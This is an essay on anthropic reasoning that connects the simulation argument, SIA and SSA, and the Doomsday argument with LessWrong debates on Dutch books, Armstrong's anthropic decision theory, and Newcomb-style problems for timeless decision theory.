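Suppose a fraction a of unsimulated civilizations run N simulated histories each, with as many people in each history as in the original. The simulated share of all people is then aN/(aN + 1). If one civilization in a thousand runs a million histories, that share is 1,000/1,001. Extinction or lack of interest could make a so small that simulated people remain rare. Otherwise nearly everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation, and we have no way to tell that we are an exception. Bostrom gives the third proposition a "substantial probability" but thinks there is no strong evidence for or against any of the three.

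Xu uses this argument against the Great Filter version of doom, which leaves out simulated people. Suppose an intergalactic civilization creates a trillion times more people in our apparent situation, per galaxy, than young planets would if no civilization expanded. SIA then favours expansion with simulations by a trillion to one over every civilization failing to expand. Doubts about whether simulated people could be conscious hardly matter at this scale, because even a one in a million chance of it would leave the odds at a million to one.

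The number of simulations is highest when expanding civilizations use nearly all the available resources. Since civilizations expand quickly compared with the time they take to develop, roughly one expanding civilization in each region that it can reach is enough to do this. SIA then gives almost no reason to favor any view about how many others fail. According to Xu, a believer in SIA should conclude that we live in a simulation run by an intergalactic civilization, and should have no strong view on whether unsimulated planets face a late filter.

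drnickbone had noticed the same effect years earlier, but used it as a reason to reject FNC. Xu does not endorse SIA either. His point is that anyone who lets the number of observers outweigh ordinary evidence about the filter has no good reason to stop doing so when simulations come up. This seems correct, and it means that SIA does not support the filter argument's conclusion unless simulations of people like us are practically impossible.

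### Whether simulated civilizations face a doomsday of their own

Living in a simulation might not make our future any safer. In LessWrong's 2013 "Stupid Questions Thread", a commenter argued that any theory on which we live in a simulation has its own version of doomsday. The comments resemble drnickbone's and include the claim that attempts to avoid the Doomsday argument end up reproducing it. Their authorship is unconfirmed because stored copies of the thread omit the names.

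In the argument, simulations within simulations form a branching tree. If k civilizations run m simulations each, there are mk simulated civilizations plus the original. The share of civilizations that run simulations is k/(mk + 1), or about 1/m. For m = 2 this is just under a half, and for m = 1,000 it is just under one in a thousand. With finite computing power the tree must stop somewhere, so if m is large, nearly every civilization is at the end of a branch. Ours would then probably end before it could run simulations.

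One commenter pointed out that the two kinds of civilization are about equally common when m = 2, and asked why a civilization capable of running vast numbers of simulations would run only two. According to a further reply, the average number of simulations per world must be low because most worlds run none. The average over the whole tree is indeed always below 1, at mk/(mk + 1), but the result depends on how many simulations a civilization runs if it runs any.

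The same reply made the better point that worlds at the ends of branches may contain fewer people. If worlds that run simulations have s times as many people as the others, the share of people living in them is about s/(s + m − 1). For m = 1,000, worlds that run simulations would need about a thousand times as many people as the others to hold half of all people. Simulations with only a few conscious inhabitants could produce such a difference, but the reply gave no reason to expect one that large.

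Bostrom agrees that most civilizations would never run simulations of their own unless the underlying universe allows infinite computation. He thinks simulators could prevent a civilization from using too much computing power, or shut it down soon after it begins to. Even a shutdown need not end the lives of the individuals in it. The tree therefore suggests that simulated civilizations are limited in what they do, which is a much weaker claim than that they die. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, quotes a more pessimistic 2006 paper by Jenkins, who expected simulations to end when the technology to create them first became widely available, making long-range planning beyond that date futile. Thomas calls this highly speculative, though he thinks the risk may deserve attention if we probably live in a simulation.

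Thomas also denies that running many simulations must make it more probable that we are in one. In a simple case of the tree, an original civilization runs 1,000 simulations, and none of those runs any of its own. Someone who knows only this should put the odds that they live in a simulation at 1,000 to 1. If their civilization then runs a simulation, they know it is the original.

The 2013 comments also criticise a model by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In his Singularity Summit talk *Why Now?*, Tallinn (2012) tries to explain why we live so close to the singularity, the creation of a superintelligence that transforms the world. He imagines superintelligences that are too far apart to exchange signals, so they simulate one another instead. To find interesting partners, they search through possible histories. They run one history up to a superintelligence, go back a step and vary it,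 then go back two steps, and so on, without computing a shared past twice. The number of simulated moments therefore rises exponentially towards the singularity.

The commenter replied that this explains too much. If the number of histories doubles at every step, half of all moments fall in the last step. With yearly steps, only about one moment in a thousand is more than ten years from the end. With one-second steps, we should expect to be in the last few seconds. Another participant thought a decade was close enough. A decade is close compared with human history, but not with a one-second step.

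That participant also suggested that simulators might branch only at historical turning points, such as the origin of humans or the invention of language. This would remove the crowding into the last second. But if language were the last turning point, simulated moments would be spread over many thousands of years, and Tallinn's explanation for our being near the singularity would fail. The model needs a turning point shortly before our time, and nobody in the exchange gave an independent reason for one. In *Our Reality*, a more recent proposal, a superintelligence simulates many histories leading from biology to AI to learn what rivals it might meet. It saves computing power by faking most of human history, which could place most conscious moments near the singularity without a branching tree.

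Stuart Armstrong showed that the inference also depends on the anthropic rule. In his example, one tree of simulations ends at our stage and another continues one stage further, but both have eight civilizations at our stage. SIA favors neither tree, because it counts only people in our situation. It also doesn't favor a tree over eight separate histories. One can therefore use SIA without expecting to be in the last second, but SIA does not support Tallinn's model either.

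### What the simulation argument shares with the Doomsday argument

In *Re: The Simulation Argument*, a mailing-list message of December 2001, Bostrom rejected a critic's claim that the simulation argument is a version of the Doomsday argument. The Doomsday argument puts people who can tell themselves apart into one reference class. For example, someone born in the year 3000 would know that they were not born in ours. The simulation argument compares people whose experiences give them no way to tell which of them they are. One can accept this comparison without accepting the Doomsday argument's reference class.

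Richmond (2017), in *Why Doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments*, nevertheless considers Doomsday arguments stronger than simulation arguments, though he thinks anthropic reasoners should accept neither. He argues that people sympathetic to Doomsday reasoning have particular reason to resist Bostrom's conclusions. The two authors may be right about different premises, since the simulation argument makes a weaker assumption about self-location but also requires claims about future computers and conscious simulations that the Doomsday argument doesn't need.

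Thomas presents a newer argument that we probably live in a simulation, and it shows how closely the two subjects are connected. He objects that the usual argument needs evidence that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones. If we live in a simulation, we know little about the world outside it, so our evidence is no longer a reliable guide to that ratio. He therefore starts by supposing that we do not live in one. Let r be the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people in circumstances like ours. If r is known, the odds of being simulated are r to 1, so for each possible r,

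P(simulated, r) = r × P(unsimulated, r).

Summing over the finite values of r and dividing by P(unsimulated) shows that the odds of being simulated are at least as high as the expected value of r for someone who is unsimulated. Suppose that, if we are unsimulated, there is one chance in a thousand that our descendants will run a billion simulations of our century, and that otherwise no such simulations will ever exist. The expected value of r is then a million, so the odds that we live in a simulation are at least a million to one.

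Doomsday reasoning lowers the one-in-a-thousand probability of the world with a billion simulations. Under SSA, with only these two possibilities and all the people in one reference class, an unsimulated person is a billion times less typical in that world. If we suppose that we are unsimulated, the probability of that world falls to about one in a trillion. The expected ratio then falls from a million to about one in a thousand, so we probably do not live in a simulation. SIA cancels the reduction and restores the odds of a million to one.

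## Betting on doom and the link to the decision-theory posts

In the comments on drnickbone's second post, the disagreement about birth rank with endoself turned into one about betting. endoself, a LessWrong user, had recommended Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) and defended updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent picks the strategy that looks best from its prior, where a strategy is a complete plan for what to do after each possible observation. It then follows that strategy without revising its probabilities as evidence comes in. In *All of endoself's Comments + Replies*, endoself describes this as optimizing yourself "viewed as a function from observations to actions".

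The bet concerned two infinite worlds, H3.1, where civilizations average 200 billion observers, and H3.2, where they average a trillion times as many. endoself would be surprised to be among the first 200 billion observers of a civilization in H3.2, but did not think this was a reason to abandon a plan chosen beforehand. drnickbone replied that agents still have to bet. If a slip pays 1 unit of utility when H3.1 is true, the amount of utility an agent will give up for it works like a probability and should surely change with the evidence.

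endoself answered with a puzzle by the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh. In its usual form, a fair coin determines whether one person in a group of ten becomes a "decider" or nine do. If the deciders all say "yea", a charity gets $100 when there is one decider and $1,000 when there are nine. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way. Beforehand "yea" is worth $550 on average, so "nay" is the better plan. But people who learn that they are deciders, and update on it, will think nine deciders nine times as probable as one. They then value "yea" at $910 and switch, which costs the charity $150 on average. endoself thought that raising one's price for H3.1 after learning a low birth rank was the same mistake. A utilitarian choosing in advance would never pay more than the prior probability of H3.1, whatever they went on to observe.

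drnickbone doubted that any price should be so rigid. If you have already seen the winning lottery numbers and someone offers you the matching ticket for $1, you should buy it. An agent who measures background radiation of 3 kelvin should likewise bet against a 1 kelvin universe. endoself agreed about the radiation, since the best strategy can prescribe different bets after different observations, but still saw no reason to change the price of H3.1.

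### The Dutch book

drnickbone then argued that a constant price exposes the agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Let H3.1 and H3.2 each have a prior probability of 1/2, and call a birth rank low if it is among the first quadrillion in its civilization. Practically everyone has a low rank on H3.1 and hardly anyone does on H3.2. Before learning their rank, an agent who gives the two worlds even odds should accept two bets:

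1. Pay 1/2 for a slip that pays 1 if their rank is low and H3.1 is true.
2. Pay 1/4 for a slip that pays 1/2 if their rank is high.

If their rank is high, they collect 1/2 after spending 3/4, a loss of 1/4. If it is low, the second slip is worthless and the first has become a plain bet on H3.1. An agent who still prices H3.1 at 1/2 will sell the first slip for that amount, and so also loses 1/4.

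The remedy, taken from Armstrong, is to commit in advance to keeping the first slip unless someone offers nearly 1 for it. A UDT agent needs no explicit commitment, because it does whatever it should have committed to. It will therefore price H3.1 at nearly 1 after learning that its rank is low, which drnickbone pointed out is a Doomsday shift.

endoself objected that drnickbone was still updating between bets. The right method is to value the strategy of accepting each bet, counting everyone who would follow it. Expected values add up, so bets that are each worth taking on this method cannot add up to a certain loss. In infinite worlds, however, the method gives no answer. On H3.1 the first bet wins 1/2 for infinitely many agents and loses 1/2 for infinitely many others, and the sum depends on the order in which one adds them. endoself concluded that UDT could recommend neither accepting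 nor refusing until someone found a better way to handle infinities.

drnickbone answered that this problem arises only for agents who care about other agents' bets. An agent who cares only about their own winnings has nothing infinite to add up, and the constant price costs them 1/4. The point also applies to agents who do care about others. Since every agent in every world loses 1/4, nobody needs to add up the losses to see that refusing all the bets would be better.

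But the Dutch book shows only that the price of H3.1 cannot be 1/2 both before and after the agent learns their rank. The agent can avoid it by raising the later price, as drnickbone did, or by lowering the earlier one, which leaves no Doomsday shift. The choice depends on the agent's goals.

### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) replaces anthropic probabilities with decisions linked across similar agents. His main example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters toss a fair coin and then put her to sleep. They wake her once if the coin fell heads and twice if it fell tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. At each waking they offer her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails.

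If Beauty wants to raise as much money as possible for some cause, she should pay up to £2/3. At that price she loses £2/3 on heads and gains £1/3 twice on tails. If she cares about the average result per waking, the two gains on tails count as one and she should pay only up to £1/2. She would pay the same prices if she used SIA and SSA respectively to estimate the probability of tails, but Armstrong derives both while treating the coin as fair.

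An ADT agent finds all the decisions linked to its own and chooses as if it controlled them all, using the ordinary probabilities of the different worlds. In the 2011 version, two decisions are linked if the agent can prove that they will be the same, even when it uses that proof in deciding. These linked decisions take the place of SSA's reference class. drnickbone noticed that this means one can't avoid the Doomsday shift by picking a convenient class. For a UDT agent, the class would contain every decision made by UDT agents anywhere.

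Using ordinary probabilities avoids counting the extra waking twice. If Beauty gave tails the 2/3 probability that SIA recommends and also counted both wakings, she would pay up to 80p. At that price she would lose 80p on heads and gain only 40p on tails. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses double-counting and Dutch books as objections to combining SIA or SSA with evidential decision theory, under which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what its copies will do.

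In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) calls ADT the anthropic version of UDT. When a commenter on *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* asked why ADT needed a separate name, Armstrong agreed that it was only a fragment of UDT, but thought its results would interest people who study anthropics.

### The same bets in a finite world

A finite case avoids the problem of infinite sums. Suppose H1 and H2 are equally probable, and there are N = 200 billion observers if H1 is true and a trillion times as many if H2 is true. A rank is low if it is among the first 200 billion. Everyone can buy, for a price x, a slip that pays 1 if H1 is true.

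Consider first an agent who wants to maximize everyone's total winnings. Before anyone knows their rank, all observers make the same choice, so the slip is worth buying if

1/2 × N(1 − x) − 1/2 × 10^12 N x ≥ 0,

which means paying at most about 10^-12. Among people who know that their rank is low, N would buy the slip on either hypothesis. The condition is then 1/2 × N(1 − x) − 1/2 × N x ≥ 0, and the highest acceptable price is 1/2.

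An agent who maximizes average winnings pays up to 1/2 at first, because the number of buyers makes no difference to an average when everybody buys. After learning that their rank is low, they allow for the fact that only one observer in a trillion has such a rank on H2. A loss there reduces the average by just x/10^12, so the condition becomes

1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x/10^12 ≥ 0,

and they will pay almost 1.

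| Agent's rule | Price before learning rank | Price after learning it is low | Result of drnickbone's bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the total | about 10^-12 | 1/2 | Breaks even |
| Maximize the average | 1/2 | almost 1 | Wins or loses 1/4 |
| Pay 1/2 regardless | 1/2 | 1/2 | Always loses 1/4 |

The last column assumes that each agent trades at the highest price they would accept. The total maximizer pays almost nothing for the first slip and nearly 1/2 for the second, then recovers 1/2 whether their rank is high or low. Only the agent with the constant price is certain to lose. As Armstrong says, Dutch books do not favour SIA over SSA, and he takes this as strong evidence that conventional probability is the wrong tool for these problems.

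endoself was therefore right about what a total utilitarian should pay after learning a low rank, but wrong to recommend the same price beforehand. drnickbone's last reply on the subject comes close to this. It gives SSA odds to agents who care about their own winnings or the average, and SIA odds to those who care about the total within a limited region, though drnickbone still expected the Great Filter to produce a Doomsday shift for them.

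Total and average maximizers should both still bet heavily on 3 kelvin after measuring it, because far more people get that reading if it is correct. The same number of people have a low birth rank under H1 and H2, so having one gives the total maximizer no such reason to favour H1.

drnickbone's answer for selfish agents is less secure. In 2011 Armstrong gave all of them SSA-like odds, but his 2017 paper distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. Some agents care about whoever has their psychology, and these bet like average utilitarians. Others care only about one physical person and give no value to worlds in which that person never exists. Since any particular person is more likely to exist in the larger world, these agents bet like total utilitarians and make no Doomsday shift.

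Average utilitarians may not bet on doom either. Armstrong shows that the price Beauty will pay for her coupon rises from £1/2 towards £2/3 if she averages over a large outside population as well as her own copies. An outside population also matters with H1 and H2. If the average includes vastly more beings elsewhere than humanity would have even on H2, the number of humans hardly changes the average, and the price an average utilitarian will pay after learning they have a low rank falls to about 1/2.

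### Infinite totals and people who already know their rank

drnickbone had a further objection to maximizing the total. Such an agent will bet that the universe is infinite at almost any odds, since a correct guess pays off infinitely many times and a wrong one costs only a finite amount. Once the agent believes that the universe is infinite, total utility is infinite whatever they do. drnickbone thought this left personal or average utility as the only sensible goals, and so gave another reason why SIA could not defeat the Doomsday argument.

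Armstrong replies that ADT works as in the finite case if utilities are bounded or if there are only finitely many options. Limiting the options does not seem enough, because even with only two options, buying or refusing the H3.1 slip, a total utilitarian cannot compare them when the gains and losses are both infinite.

In a later exchange with endoself, drnickbone described a weighting that would make such sums finite. Each observer gets a weight of 2^-L, where L is the combined length in bits of a computer program that generates a universe and another that picks out the observer in it. drnickbone thought this scheme had no bias towards very large universes but still produced a Doomsday shift. The shift might be smaller than usual if the program that picks us out selects biological observers from before advanced AI, because later observers would then not count.

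The Dutch book also requires a time when the agent does not know their rank. Armstrong calls this the "ignorant rational baby" stage and uses it in Bostrom's story of Adam and Eve, who have an even chance of producing 10^24 descendants. One coupon pays them £1 if they have no descendants, and another pays them £1 if they do. Selfish agents who have always known that they are Adam and Eve value the two equally. If everyone starts out ignorant and selfish, they will value the first about 5 × 10^23 times as highly, because if there were descendants, they would almost certainly be among them and get nothing. An agent who makes a binding commitment at that stage will keep to those odds even after learning that they are Adam.

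Real people never go through such a stage. Armstrong considers agents who keep the promises they would have made at that stage, and says this could help them agree on a fair division of goods. He is not sure that consistency requires them to keep these promises when nobody can exploit them. drnickbone's UDT agent keeps such promises automatically, but nobody can use the Dutch book against a person who knew roughly where they stood in history before they placed their first bet.

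### Whether anyone would act on doom

Armstrong argued in 2011 that the Doomsday argument does not arise in ADT. Only SSA-like agents would make the Doomsday shift, and he thought these agents would not bet to prevent human extinction because they were selfish or average utilitarians and it did not directly concern them. drnickbone found this "just plain wrong". An average utilitarian would care about the suffering of people who lived through the catastrophe, and a selfish person would worry about being one of them.

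A simple case supports drnickbone. A disaster has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity after 200 billion people have lived, when the total would otherwise reach 200 trillion. Everyone alive can make a sacrifice that reduces the chance to 4 percent, and lives are equally good apart from the disaster and the sacrifice. People who considered only those now alive, at the stated odds, would accept a sacrifice of at most 1 percent of the harm the disaster would do to each of them. Average utilitarians would accept about 24 percent. If humanity survives, their sacrifice barely lowers the average over 200 trillion people, so nearly all of the expected loss comes from the 4 percent of cases where humanity ends.

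Armstrong's 2017 paper accepts that average utilitarians can behave as if they feared doom. Let X be an event with probability p that ensures humanity's survival, and Y an independent event with the same probability. Humanity has Ω people in total if X happens and ω if it does not. A coupon that pays £1 on X adds p/Ω to expected average utility, and one that pays £1 on Y adds

p[p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω].

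With p = 1/2 and the same two populations, the coupon on Y is worth about 500 times as much. Armstrong attributes this to a quirk of average utilitarian preferences, since a pound raises the average more when fewer people share it. That fairly explains why the agent prefers Y, but the same quirk would lead average utilitarians to make large sacrifices to prevent a disaster.

### A predictor that simulates the player

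drnickbone wrote about linked decisions again in *Problematic Problems for TDT*. The post starts from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor called Omega offers two boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1 million if Omega predicted that the player would take only B, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both, since the contents are already fixed, and CDT agents leave with $1,000. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if its decision also settled the result of any accurate simulation of it. It takes only B and gets $1 million.

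In drnickbone's first variation, Omega has already simulated a TDT agent facing this problem, and filled box B only if that agent took B alone. A real TDT agent knows that its choice and the simulation's are the same, so it takes only B and gets $1 million. A CDT agent can work out that the simulation also took only B, take both boxes and get $1,001,000. drnickbone considered the problem fair because the payoff depends only on which boxes the player takes. Some commenters disagreed because every player except the TDT agent knows that it is not the simulation.

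One suggestion was to let TDT agents look for differences between themselves and the simulated agent. If Omega simulated a program called Alice, an otherwise identical program called Bob could tell that it was not Alice and safely take both boxes. But Alice would still do worse than CDT, and agents that distinguish themselves this way might fail to co-operate with one another in other problems. Omega could also withhold the simulated program's code, and then no version of TDT could tell whether it was the simulation.

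The sequel, *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*, followed on 25 May 2012. In it, drnickbone discussed strategies of this kind and noted that small changes to the problem defeat them. A commenter on the first post recalled one such change from the sequel. Omega tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads or a TDT agent on tails. The TDT agent takes only B and averages $500,000. The CDT agent takes both and averages $501,000, because it gets $1,000 on heads and $1,001,000 on tails. The TDT agent would gain nothing by imitating the CDT agent, since both would then get $1,000. Another commenter denied that CDT was superior here, because a CDT agent that took only B would average $1 million.

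The decision-theory post is linked to the anthropic discussion by ADT, which drnickbone lists with TDT and UDT among the theories that are supposed to outperform CDT when others can predict an agent's choices. In the post, drnickbone adds that agents using these theories generally behave as a CDT agent would wish it had committed itself to behaving, and relied on the same idea in the exchange with endoself. The post does not discuss birth ranks or the Doomsday argument, and SSA and SIA would not differ on its opening problem, because the simulated TDT agent and the real one both exist whatever happens.

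The coin version is closer to Sleeping Beauty, though neither drnickbone nor the commenter who described it draws the comparison. A TDT agent facing Omega has no copy on heads and one copy on tails, just as Beauty wakes once or twice. If the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation, SSA gives it a 1/4 chance of being one and SIA gives it 1/3. If it cares only about the real player's money, it doesn't need to decide between SSA and SIA. It chooses for both copies at once and, with even odds on the coin, expects $500,000 from taking only B and $1,000 from taking both.
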